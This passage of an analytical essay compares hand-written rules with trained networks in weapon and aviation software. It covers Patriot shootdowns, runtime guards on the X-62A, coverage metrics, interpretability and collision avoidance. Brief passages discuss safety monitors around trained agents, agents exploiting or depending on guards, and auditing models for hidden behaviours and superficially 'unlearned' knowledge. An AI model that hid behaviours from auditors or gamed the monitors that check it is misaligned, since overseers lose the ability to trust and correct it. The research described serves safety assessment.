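Hawley concludes that mistakes like those of 2003 will always be possible and must count as normal accidents in Perrow's sense. But the shootdowns did not surprise him. In 1992 he had written an unpublished paper on the dangers of automated air defence, and a specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him that he had predicted everything that happened. Hawley explains that researchers in his field can predict the kinds of error that will occur but not when or how often.

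Ding, a political scientist, thinks the term "normal" places too little blame on the people who bought and built the software. He traces military software accidents to "waterfall" development, in which a contractor completes the requirements, design, programming and testing one after another. The soldiers who will use the system have little say until the testing stage, when changing the basic design costs too much. Problems they could have pointed out early reach the battlefield.

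He has good evidence for this in the Tornado case. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor told operators about it in training. *Exquisite Defense Fails in Practice*, from the US government spending watchdog POGO, quotes the Pentagon's test office as reporting in fiscal year 2000 that the newest version of Patriot had problems with classification, identification and track management. Dhahran also fits. Ding says it was not a normal accident, because specialists understood the cause and had a fix. He blames the distance between the programmers and the soldiers who left the system running.

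Ding concedes that Perrow's theory best fits the F/A-18 shootdown, since developers would have struggled to foresee false tracks from neighbouring radars. He may concede too much, because if Riggs is right about Jordan and Kuwait, soldiers knew about the false tracks before the invasion, though probably too late for the developers to redesign anything. The standby order is better evidence for Perrow's theory, because commanders introduced it to make the system safer and the order failed within days.

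The Tornado shootdown resembles what Perrow called a normal accident, but it doesn't fully meet his definition. A hidden IFF fault, missing codes, delayed radios and broad classification criteria combined to cause it, much as small failures had combined at Three Mile Island. But Perrow used the term only for accidents in which everyone had tried hard to be safe, and the Army had left a known classification fault uncorrected.

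Ding's other cases support his argument but do not show how much the waterfall method adds to the risk. One is the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. Its Aegis combat system correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but the crew reported it as descending. In the 1970s, an engineer with combat experience had argued unsuccessfully for a display of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Ding quotes him as saying that the Navy's review of the requirements amounted to one meeting of a few hours. Ding contrasts this with flight-planning software that the Air Force developed with continual feedback from users, and that its programmers repaired within 12 hours during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. That is one success in a less dangerous task, as he partly acknowledges, and he does not examine waterfall systems that have worked safely.

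The two explanations overlap, because Hawley also criticises the waterfall method and Ding relies heavily on Hawley's work. They differ mainly on whether better development could have prevented the accidents. It probably could have corrected the classification criteria, but it would not have delivered the battery's radios or repaired the Tornado's IFF. Ding's objection would also apply to a trained classifier. If the contractor chose the training tracks at the start and operators first saw the results in final testing, the Army could discover that a kind of aircraft was missing from the training data as late as it discovered a bad rule.

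A smarter classifier is also an old proposal. Hawley reports that Patriot's developers had pursued technical fixes for the known misclassifications, including more artificial intelligence, while the hardware and crew together still classified and identified tracks unreliably. After the war, the Army upgraded the software and tried out a new coordination centre to give crews a fuller picture. In the 2006 operational test of these changes, mistaken shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". These conditions included lost or wrongly matched tracks and broken network connections. The Army's evaluators concluded that training did not fully prepare operators for the demands of the new software.

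## Whether the trained function replaces the rules or is added to them

The argument that trained functions simplify weapon software holds only if engineers remove the rules those functions make unnecessary. In two trials, on the F-35 and a modified F-16, engineers kept existing software beside the trained function or wrote new software to constrain it. An American start-up, however, has demonstrated a weapon in which a trained model replaces hand-written mission rules.

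### Two answers on the F-35's display

On 23 February, Lockheed Martin (2026) announced that it had flown a trained model on an F-35 in a test called Project Overwatch. The model identifies emitters, such as radars, from their radio signals. The company describes it as the first tactical AI model to put an independent identification on a pilot's display in flight. According to Breaking Defense's *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts*, the model is small enough to run on the jet's own computers, and Lockheed paid for its development.

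The threat library stayed in place. A Lockheed spokesperson told Trevithick that the model was meant to augment the current system, and that the pilot saw the old and new identifications in the same format. The software therefore gained a component without losing any. An advantage is that the pilot still has the older identification if the model proves unreliable.

The second answer is most obviously useful when the library has no match for a signal, or several possible ones. Lockheed says the model resolved such ambiguities during the flight. A conflict between two definite answers is also informative, because it shows that at least one is wrong. A trained classifier working alone may give a confident answer to an unfamiliar signal, and a second identifier partly guards against that.

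Someone has to decide what happens when the two identifiers disagree. If each can report "hostile", "friendly" or "unknown", there are nine possible pairs of answers, and the answers differ in six of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each identifier misses 5% of hostile radars and reports 5% of harmless ones as hostile, and that their errors are independent.

| When the aircraft warns the pilot | Hostile radars missed | Harmless radars reported as hostile |
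|---|---|---|
| The library reports a threat | 5% | 5% |
| Either identifier reports a threat | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Both identifiers report a threat | 9.75% | 0.25% |

Adding the model makes one kind of error much rarer and almost doubles the other. The choice between the last two rows is a new hand-written rule. The gain shrinks if the identifiers fail on the same signals. If the model misses half of the hostile radars that the library misses, a system that warns when either identifier does will still miss 2.5% of all hostile radars, ten times as many as in the table. Both identifiers could easily miss a radar mode that an enemy has kept secret.

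In the test, Lockheed left the pilot to settle disagreements between the two identifiers. That is reasonable in a trial meant to compare two systems, but it is hard to reconcile with the company's argument that operators have no time to synthesise data in combat. Lockheed's announcement doesn't say how often the identifiers disagreed or which was right when they did.

Two identifiers also need two sets of data. Lockheed's engineers labelled new emitters with an automated tool, retrained the model within minutes and reloaded it for the next flight. Trevithick points out that the total time is unknown, including the time to transfer the data from one jet to another. Breaking Defense reports that the Air Force already updates its signal files within hours for a growing number of systems, though the process can take months for older aircraft. If both identifiers stay in service, engineers will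 have to add each new radar to both the library and the training data, or the two will identify it differently.

### The software around the X-62A's agents

The X-62A is an F-16 that the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School converted to fly under experimental control software. Trained networks flew it on 12 flights in December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. In 2023 they flew it against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, describes these as the first such dogfights in the air in *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024). The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

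In *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) reports that the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. This figure may count the same line several times, and it doesn't separate changes to the agents from changes to the hand-written code around them. Since engineers usually store a network's weights as data, much of the total was probably ordinary code.

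Some of this work added limits that the agents had not learned. The agents taught themselves to dogfight in billions of simulated runs and consistently beat human pilots in simulation. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, and that the team added them before the live dogfights. The team also wrote safety algorithms for the AI pilot and sometimes revised the flight control software within a day, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). Human pilots stayed on board and could disengage the agent, though they never had to during the dogfights.

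In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google suggested that machine-learning code might make up at most 5% of a mature system. The rest would be "glue code", ordinary code that connects general-purpose learning software to everything else. They did not measure aircraft software, and the X-62A's total is not detailed enough to confirm their rough estimate.

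Engineers are still adding software of this kind. In 2026 Lockheed Martin reported that it had trained an agent to evade missiles and flown it on the X-62A through more than 100 test points. The Aviationist (2026) reports that the trial also included new monitoring algorithms, which compare an agent's behaviour in flight with its behaviour in simulation.

### How a runtime guard works

AFRL credits the X-62A's safety trip system with making it possible to change an agent and fly it again within hours. Such a system is a runtime guard, separate software that monitors a trained function or a human pilot during operation and overrides either one when a limit is about to be crossed. Defense News (2024) reports that before the X-62A trials, the military used automation for predictable parts of flight with known rules. The article's example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto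 GCAS), a guard for human pilots.

The U.S. Air Force's *Demonstration of how the Auto GCAS works* describes a process with roughly these steps:

1. The system continually predicts the aircraft's path.
2. It compares that path with a profile of the ground, which it builds from stored elevation data.
3. While the two do not touch, it leaves the pilot's commands alone.
4. When they touch, an autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the ground.
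5. Control then returns to the pilot, who can also stop the recovery at any time.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how Auto GCAS saved a student pilot in May 2016. The pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The system recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving at least 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014.

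A guard has to act while recovery is still possible. Suppose a network is flying a jet over flat ground and losing 200 metres of height every second. Rolling upright takes one second, and the pull-up then slows the descent by 40 metres per second every second. The jet loses 200 metres during the roll and another 500 during the pull-up, so it needs 700 metres to recover. If a guard checks ten times a second and finds the jet at 710 metres, it has to take over then, because the jet would be at 690 by the next check. The calculation is the same whether a faulty sensor or a gap in the training data led the network to dive.

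That independence is the main argument for guards. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues note that a guard does not become harder to check as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the check when they change that controller. This removes part of the difficulty with retraining. They add that a guard should increase the confidence a controller already deserves, and cannot replace it. A guard's guarantee also depends on how well its model of the aircraft matches reality.

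The same method would offer more limited protection in a missile battery. A guard could block any launch at a track with a valid IFF reply, which would restore the first of the invented rules and protect track D, the friendly aircraft in a steep dive. It could not protect a friendly jet whose IFF set had failed. Auto GCAS can assess a dive from height and speed without evaluating the pilot's tactics, but a battery has no equally simple way to measure whether a silent aircraft is friendly, so a guard that could identify one would have to be a better classifier than the one it guards.

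### When the guard and the trained function affect each other

Auto GCAS switches abruptly between the pilot and the autopilot. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a guard on the X-62A that blends the two:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × safe command, with λ = e^(−βh).

Here h is the smallest margin the jet would have during a safe escape manoeuvre, and β sets how close to the limit the jet must be before the guard has a noticeable effect. If β were 0.01 per foot, the guard would have less than 1% of the control at a margin of 500 feet, 37% at 100 feet and all of it at zero.

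In September 2024 a human pilot deliberately flew at the limits, and the guard passed all 14 test points. The jet stayed within its altitude and position limits but briefly exceeded the g limit by fractions of a g, because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than in the guard's simplified model. The jet also lost speed rapidly in some tests. Singletary and colleagues think further limits might prevent this.

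Near the altitude limits, the pilot and the guard made the jet bounce gently up and down. As the pilot pushed towards the limit, the guard took a larger share of control and moved the aircraft back. As the margin grew, the guard's share fell and the pilot's push took over again. The team could have reduced the bouncing by giving the guard more control, but chose to preserve the pilot's authority. A trained agent that kept pushing towards a limit could cause the same motion. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related guard around a neural network in an X-62A simulation, where the guard needed tuning to prevent violations.

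Interaction can also help. The first pilot Auto GCAS saved was conscious enough to pull back on the stick as well. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the pilot reached 7 g and recovered about 1,300 feet higher than the system would have alone.

Training adds a less visible interaction, because an agent that has always had a guard may come to depend on it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, and docking one in three. For docking, the guard enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached its target, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres. Some agents lost points whenever the guard stepped in. The researchers then tested each agent with the guard on and off.

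| Task | Penalty when the guard stepped in | Success, guard on | Success, guard off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | no | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | no | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | yes | 89% | 92% |

The fall from 92% to 34% probably occurred because those agents had never experienced the consequences of approaching too fast. The effect varied, even among agents that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. The table covers one learning method and one type of guard. Across all the experiments, agents that trained without a guard but lost points for breaking the limits were consistently among the best when they had to work without one.

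*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports that an agent can also take advantage of a guard. Its agents chose a command and how long to wait before the next one. Those trained without a guard needed 1.27 to 1.84 times as many control steps as those trained with one, because the guard made longer waits safe. Engineers can therefore replace a trained function without checking the guard again, but they may have to retrain the function if they loosen or remove the guard.

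Multiple safeguards can also interfere with one another. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical test in which a network would fly an aircraft into formation. A software filter would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside the test range, a separate monitor would watch limits such as speed and angle of attack, and a safety pilot would watch everything. The filter has to work within the monitor's limits. If it turned the aircraft too violently to avoid a collision, the monitor would switch off both the network and the filter and hand the aircraft to the pilot mid-manoeuvre.

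Their design for that one aircraft has 17 kinds of signal between the network, the guards, the crew and the other equipment, and six of them begin or end at the filter. The team added six feedback signals because of the hazard analysis, including the filter's settings and a record of what it did. They also warn that two controllers of equal rank may send conflicting commands if nobody has specified which one prevails. The speed exception and the corridor rule posed a similar difficulty, but here the conflict is between components.

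### A weapon without mission rules

Fury, from the California start-up Scout AI, comes closer to replacing the rules. Autonomous vehicles have largely followed mission plans made of long chains of if-then conditions. According to New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones*, Fury instead uses a vision-language-action model, a trained network that takes in camera images and an order in ordinary language and produces actions. If a commander tells it to find the red vehicle, Fury works out how to do so, sends other drones to scout if necessary, and changes the plan if something blocks the way.

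In February, Scout AI (2026) showed Fury directing a ground vehicle and several drones in central California without scripted control. TechSpot describes a test in which the system found a target and destroyed it with an explosive drone. A model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and passed parts of it to models of about 10 billion parameters on the vehicles. These smaller models sent commands to the drive and flight controls.

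Fury therefore replaced the rules at the mission level, and it may also remove some glue code. According to New Atlas, it can read the technical documents for an unfamiliar drone and turn an order into instructions for that machine, so engineers would have less code to write to connect each manufacturer's product.

Fury works through each vehicle's existing flight controls and drive system, and leaves the code that keeps the vehicle stable unchanged. This division is probably sensible, because engineers can define exactly what it means for a drone to stay level, but can't define a search through unfamiliar terrain as exactly.

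Fury also creates new dependencies. If a planning model translates an order incorrectly, it can give every vehicle the wrong instructions at once. Engineers could review an if-then plan before the mission, but not instructions that a model writes during it.

The demonstrations show that the design can work, but not how reliably. Even after ten successful strikes in a row, the failure rate could be as high as about 26%, at the 95% confidence level and by the reasoning behind the 3/n rule.

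## Whether the complexity disappears or moves inside the network

When engineers replace rules with a trained function, the usual measures of software complexity improve greatly, even if the new software's behaviour is no easier to predict. This is because these measures are based on the code, while a network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights.

### What the code measures count

The best-known measure is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976. It counts the independent paths through a piece of code. A path is independent if it includes at least one step not in the paths already counted. For code with one start and one end, the score is the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one.

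The five invented rules for recognising an anti-radiation missile contain four decisions, so they score 5. The small network with 369 adjustable numbers scores 6 when written as a compact program. That program needs three loops, which run through the layers, the units in each layer and the inputs to each unit. It also needs one test that sets negative results to zero and another that treats the output unit differently. Each loop counts as a decision, as each test does, because the program must check whether to repeat it.

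| Software | Cyclomatic complexity | Possible combinations of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Five invented rules | 5 | 5 |
| 20 rules, stopping at the first that applies | 21 | 21 |
| 20 conditions that can each change a value used later | 21 | 1,048,576 |
| Network with 32 hidden units | 6 | up to about 4.3 billion |

The same program could run a network with a billion weights and would still score 6. If engineers wrote out the loops in full and used a processor instruction to set negative numbers to zero, the score would fall to 1 and the outputs would stay the same.

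The measure is a poor guide to interactions between rules too, since both sets of 20 conditions in the table score 21.

### Ten inputs and full coverage

Structural coverage has the same weakness. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) gave ten random inputs to each of 15 networks and recorded how many lines of code ran. They also measured neuron coverage, the share of a network's units, or neurons, that at least one input activated. They scaled the outputs to run from 0 to 1 where necessary and counted a neuron as active if its output was above 0.75.

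| Task (three networks each) | Code coverage | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 25.7–33.1% |
| Photographs | 100% | 0.3–1.5% |
| Steering a car | 100% | 2.5–3.9% |
| Malware in PDF files | 100% | 17.3–19.8% |
| Malware in Android apps | 100% | 10–28.6% |

The networks are old, but newer ones would probably give similar code coverage because a plain network runs the same lines of code for every input. Even a full set of 10,000 test images activated only 58% to 84% of the neurons in the digit networks.

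DeepXplore also finds errors. It starts with an ordinary input and several networks trained for the same task. It then changes the input step by step to make one network disagree with the others and to activate neurons that earlier tests missed. Nobody has to label the result, because a disagreement shows that at least one network is wrong. One steering network correctly turned left on a bend but turned right, into the guard rail, when the same image was slightly darker. On average, the tool found an error within a second on a laptop.

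A search that uses the weights can help an engineer find rare failures that random tests would miss. But it can't find an error that all the networks share, such as one they learned from the same faulty simulator.

Neuron coverage is also hard to use as a standard of adequate testing, because the same test run can look almost complete or very incomplete depending on the threshold at which a neuron counts as active. In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) measured coverage of a 54-layer image network at 99.95% with a threshold of 0.3 and 20.4% with a threshold of 0.9.

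A second problem is that neuron coverage counts neurons one at a time, while interactions depend on combinations. Suppose each input activates a random half of a network's 300 neurons. After ten inputs, fewer than one neuron on average would remain untested, but the engineer would have seen at most ten combinations. Pei and colleagues give the example of an image network with one neuron for noses and another for the colour red. Ordinary photographs may activate each neuron many times without ever showing a clown's red nose.

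### What aviation certifiers conclude

Civil aviation has the most developed rules on structural coverage. Its main software standard, DO-178C, ranks software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Developers first write tests from the requirements and then check which parts of the code those tests reached. Code that no test reached may do something nobody asked for, or it may show that a requirement or test is missing.

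*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) concludes that a network can meet the coverage targets, but that meeting them shows little about how the network behaves. Unwanted behaviour in a network has no separate lines of code, so coverage testing cannot reveal it by finding lines that were never run. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) notes that a single test case can give 100% coverage. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) adds that coverage metrics cannot detect missing requirements or insufficient training data.

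These opinions are not independent, because Dmitriev and colleagues rely on DeepXplore for the single-input result and Cofer contributed to two of the three works. But the conclusion is easy to check from the structure of the code.

DO-178C also asks developers to trace each piece of code to a requirement, but they cannot do this with a network's individual weights. Dmitriev and colleagues point out that the objectives causing most of the trouble do not apply at level D, where failures are minor, so developers can already certify a network there. Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, agreed with the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on a method for doing this. The company's small network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who makes the decision.

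For more critical software, regulators want evidence about the data and the trained model. Under the "learning assurance" approach of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), developers must show that their data represent the conditions of use, and they must quantify how well the model handles inputs it has not seen. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw tried to apply these ideas to a small aircraft system and found that they had no quantitative measure of whether their test data were sufficient.

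Cofer is more optimistic about networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, and thinks some could qualify even for level A. For these, engineers may be able to test the whole range of inputs at high resolution. The invented missile classifier is a good candidate. Dividing speed, descent and heading error into 100 steps each, and including both IFF results, gives 2 million cases, which a simulator running 1,000 a second would finish in about 33 minutes. Engineers would still need the right answer for each case, and a proof or some other argument to cover the gaps between steps.

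The same method cannot be used for images, because the number of possible 64-by-64-pixel radar images with 256 brightness levels has 9,865 digits. A network that takes in raw images may remove more hand-written code than one that takes in four readings, but it cannot be tested exhaustively.

A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has worked since 2019 on rules for machine learning in aviation, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports that the first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments and that the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

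The first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change after training, and only up to level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA is moving towards separate requirements for different areas of aviation.

The standard is not written for weapons, but if armies ranked software in the same way, a classifier that could cause a battery to shoot down an airliner would presumably be level A. The aviation industry has no agreed method for approving a classifier at that level.

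### How many formulas a network contains

Code measures miss what is in the weights, so an engineer might count the different ways the network can behave. Most simple networks set negative sums to zero, so each unit is either on or off for a given input. The list of which units are on is called the activation pattern. A network with 300 such units has at most 2^300 patterns, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

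For any given pattern of which units are on, the whole network reduces to a single weighted sum of the inputs, much like the five-weight formula for anti-radiation missiles. The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region, so the network behaves like a large collection of simple formulas, each of which applies in one region.

The number of regions can be far smaller than 2^300, because most on-off patterns never occur. In a network with one layer and one input, such as speed, each unit switches on or off at a single speed, so 300 units can divide the range of speeds into at most 301 pieces. If the same network has two inputs, each unit switches along a straight line in a plane, and 300 lines divide the plane into at most 45,151 pieces.

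| Continuous inputs | Most regions possible with 300 units in one layer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 301 |
| 2 | 45,151 |
| 3 | 4,500,251 |
| 4 | 335,291,426 |

The missile classifier has three continuous inputs and an IFF reply that is either 0 or 1, so 300 units could give it at most about 9 million regions.

More layers can in theory increase the number of regions enormously, because units in later layers can bend and fold the boundaries. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, found that this rarely happens in practice. They proved that with random starting weights, the average number of regions is limited to roughly the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs, however many layers there are. For 300 units and three inputs, that is about 27 million, ignoring constants in the formula. In their experiments, the number stayed near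 this limit during training, even on memorisation tasks that should have pushed it as high as possible.

A few million regions would be much easier for an engineer to check than 2^300. A computer that could list 9 million regions and check 1,000 a second would finish in two and a half hours. Counting each region as a separate rule also overstates the complexity, because the score changes continuously from one region to the next and thousands of neighbouring regions may give the same class.

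But the count isn't evidence that the network has removed the complexity either. The five original rules had five outcomes, and an engineer could read them all. If the 9 million regions were equally common, 6 million random tests would miss about half of them, and an error like the one on track D could lie in a region that no test reached. With images, the limit is useless because a network with thousands of inputs and only 300 units could in theory use every pattern.

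### What researchers find inside networks

Engineers could look for unplanned interactions more directly if they knew what each neuron did. Many researchers had given up on interpreting single neurons because a neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons for all its concepts uses the same neurons to represent unrelated ones.

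In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this explanation was wrong for InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. His working hypothesis is that the same is true of networks in general. He also argues that about 90% of neurons have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately.

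Other work on language models supports the same conclusion. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers can describe a model's computation as compactly with its neurons as with sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to separate mixed concepts. If this also holds for weapon classifiers, engineers could study a classifier directly, without having to rely on a second network to interpret it.

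*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its effect is easy to state, but it connects two subjects that nobody meant to connect. An automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention John.

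An engineer looking for interactions should probably worry about neurons of this kind. They resemble Perrow's common-mode connections, since a change that affects one of them could affect both subjects. Low rates can also add up, since if 10,000 neurons contributed to one answer, 1% of them would be 100. Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, although most of those neurons have some recognisable link to the fact. It is therefore easier to label individual neurons than to work out how they combine.

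*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested how many neurons a language model needs. The model sends each piece of text to a few groups of neurons. When the researchers kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen groups, the model's average prediction error rose by just 2.9%. Having fewer neurons to examine makes the main computation easier to follow, but the removed weak activations might still matter on rare inputs, which hardly affect an average.

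Larger models may also be harder to follow even when they use a smaller share of their neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each piece of text fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. The number matters more than the share because an engineer has to trace each neuron.

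These methods may be more useful for checking a change than for explaining a whole network. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron before and after further training, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. A similar comparison could show whether retraining a missile classifier on shallow descents had also changed how it handles steep ones.

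Developers sometimes use "unlearning" methods to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, but most of the methods tested in the same work appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Retraining a missile classifier might likewise suppress a bad association under the conditions in the new examples but leave it active elsewhere. The engineer would then have added an exception that isn't written down anywhere, and it would be harder to find than the speed exception in the rule set.

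Nobody can yet fully explain how a large network works. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that a full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. His Anthropic team long pursued such an account but now concentrates on work that could help AI safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour from a model's internal activity. The difficulty is consistent with the findings about neurons, since an engineer can know what most parts do and still be unable to rule out a harmful combination. Most of this research concerns language models, and a small radar classifier may be much easier to analyse.

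### Classifiers that learn the background

Networks trained on radar images can learn connections that no one planned. Many researchers have trained classifiers on MSTAR, a 1990s U.S. collection of radar images of military vehicles. The images were taken under limited conditions, so the clutter (radar echoes from the ground around a vehicle) partly indicates the vehicle's type. Weijie Li and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, found that various networks used this clutter to tell vehicles apart, some more than others.

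They measured the reliance with Shapley values, which divide a result among the things that contributed to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier gives the correct vehicle a score of 0.10 when it sees neither vehicle nor clutter, 0.70 with the vehicle alone, 0.40 with the clutter alone and 0.98 with both. Adding the clutter raises the score by 0.30 if it comes first and by 0.28 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.29. The vehicle's value is 0.59. Clutter therefore accounts for about a third of the total gain of 0.88, although it is not part of the target.

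Ordinary testing would not reveal that a network relies on background clutter to identify vehicles, because the test images have similar clutter and the shortcut still gives the right answer. The shortcut would fail when a vehicle moved to different ground. An engineer who suspects the problem can test for it by pasting each vehicle onto other backgrounds. Hand-written rules are less likely to have this fault, since an engineer would have no reason to write a rule that identifies a tank by the grass around it.

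Luettig and colleagues tested a simpler classifier that also learned less than its test results suggested. It identified the colours of LED lights from their electrical behaviour. It scored perfectly on its training and validation data, but was right 83.3% of the time with ageing lights. When the researchers connected motors or left the socket empty, it named an LED colour every time, usually with 100% confidence.

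They had expected unfamiliar devices, so they put a second small network in front to reject them. It rejected the motors and empty sockets but accepted an unfamiliar type of green LED that behaved electrically like a blue one. The readings did not contain enough information to separate the two lights, so inspecting either network's neurons would not have solved the problem, and a set of rules using the same readings would have confused the two lights too.

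## A worked case: aircraft collision avoidance from rules to network

Engineers have used hand-written rules, a computed table and neural networks to build systems that keep aircraft from colliding. Much of this work is public, so it allows a closer comparison of the three methods than weapon programs usually do.

### The rules of TCAS II

The U.S. Congress required an onboard warning system after two aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986 and killed 82 people. The result was the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), whose standard version, TCAS II, tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe its main steps:

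1. TCAS queries the other aircraft's transponder and estimates its range, bearing and altitude.
2. It extends both flight paths in straight lines to find when the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be.
3. If both figures are small, it models a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds, and picks the direction that gives more separation.
4. It advises the lowest climb or descent rate that keeps the aircraft far enough apart.

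These steps are simple, but engineers added many rules and settings to handle sensor errors, pilots who respond slowly, several intruders at once, and changes in advice during an encounter.

*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007) credits TCAS, by then on more than 25,000 aircraft, with preventing several catastrophic accidents. But in 2002 two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its advice to the other crew, but its rules did not allow the reversal. Engineers later modified the logic for that situation, much as they would add an exception to the invented missile rules.

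TCAS also gives many unnecessary warnings. In some situations, over 80% of its alerts occur during normal procedures with no risk of collision. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) add in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* that the logic is hard to modify and does not easily accept new kinds of sensor data.

### A table computed from a model

For the next system, ACAS X, engineers stopped writing the advice by hand. They wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and pilots respond, and set a penalty for each bad outcome, with a large one for a near collision and smaller ones for an alert or a reversal of advice. A computer then finds the advice with the lowest expected penalty in every situation.

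It does this by dynamic programming, which starts at the moment of a possible collision and works backwards. The expected cost of advice a in situation s is

C(s, a) = c(a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × C*(s′),

where c(a) is the cost of giving the advice, P is the probability that situation s′ comes next, and C*(s′) is the lowest cost available from there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a near collision costs 1,000 and an alert costs 10. One second before a possible collision, doing nothing leaves a 60% chance of collision, so it costs 600. Telling the pilot to climb leaves a 10% chance, so it costs 10 + 100 = 110. The computer stores 110 as the lowest cost for that situation and uses it to calculate costs one second earlier.

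The calculation took about ten minutes on one processor thread of a desktop computer, and the table occupied about 300 MB. The calculation also produced advice that surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, it can be best to wait and see which one ends up higher, a delay that TCAS does not have.

In simulation, ACAS X reduced collision risk by 47% and alerts by 40% compared with TCAS. But it gave 2,783 more alerts on approaches to parallel runways, an increase of more than a third, because the engineers had not modelled those approaches. The table has no exceptions that override one another, but someone still has to choose the model and the penalties for unwanted outcomes. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe six rounds in which experts examined the results and asked for changes.

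### From one table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns. Its horizontal logic uses seven inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. It scores five options: "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

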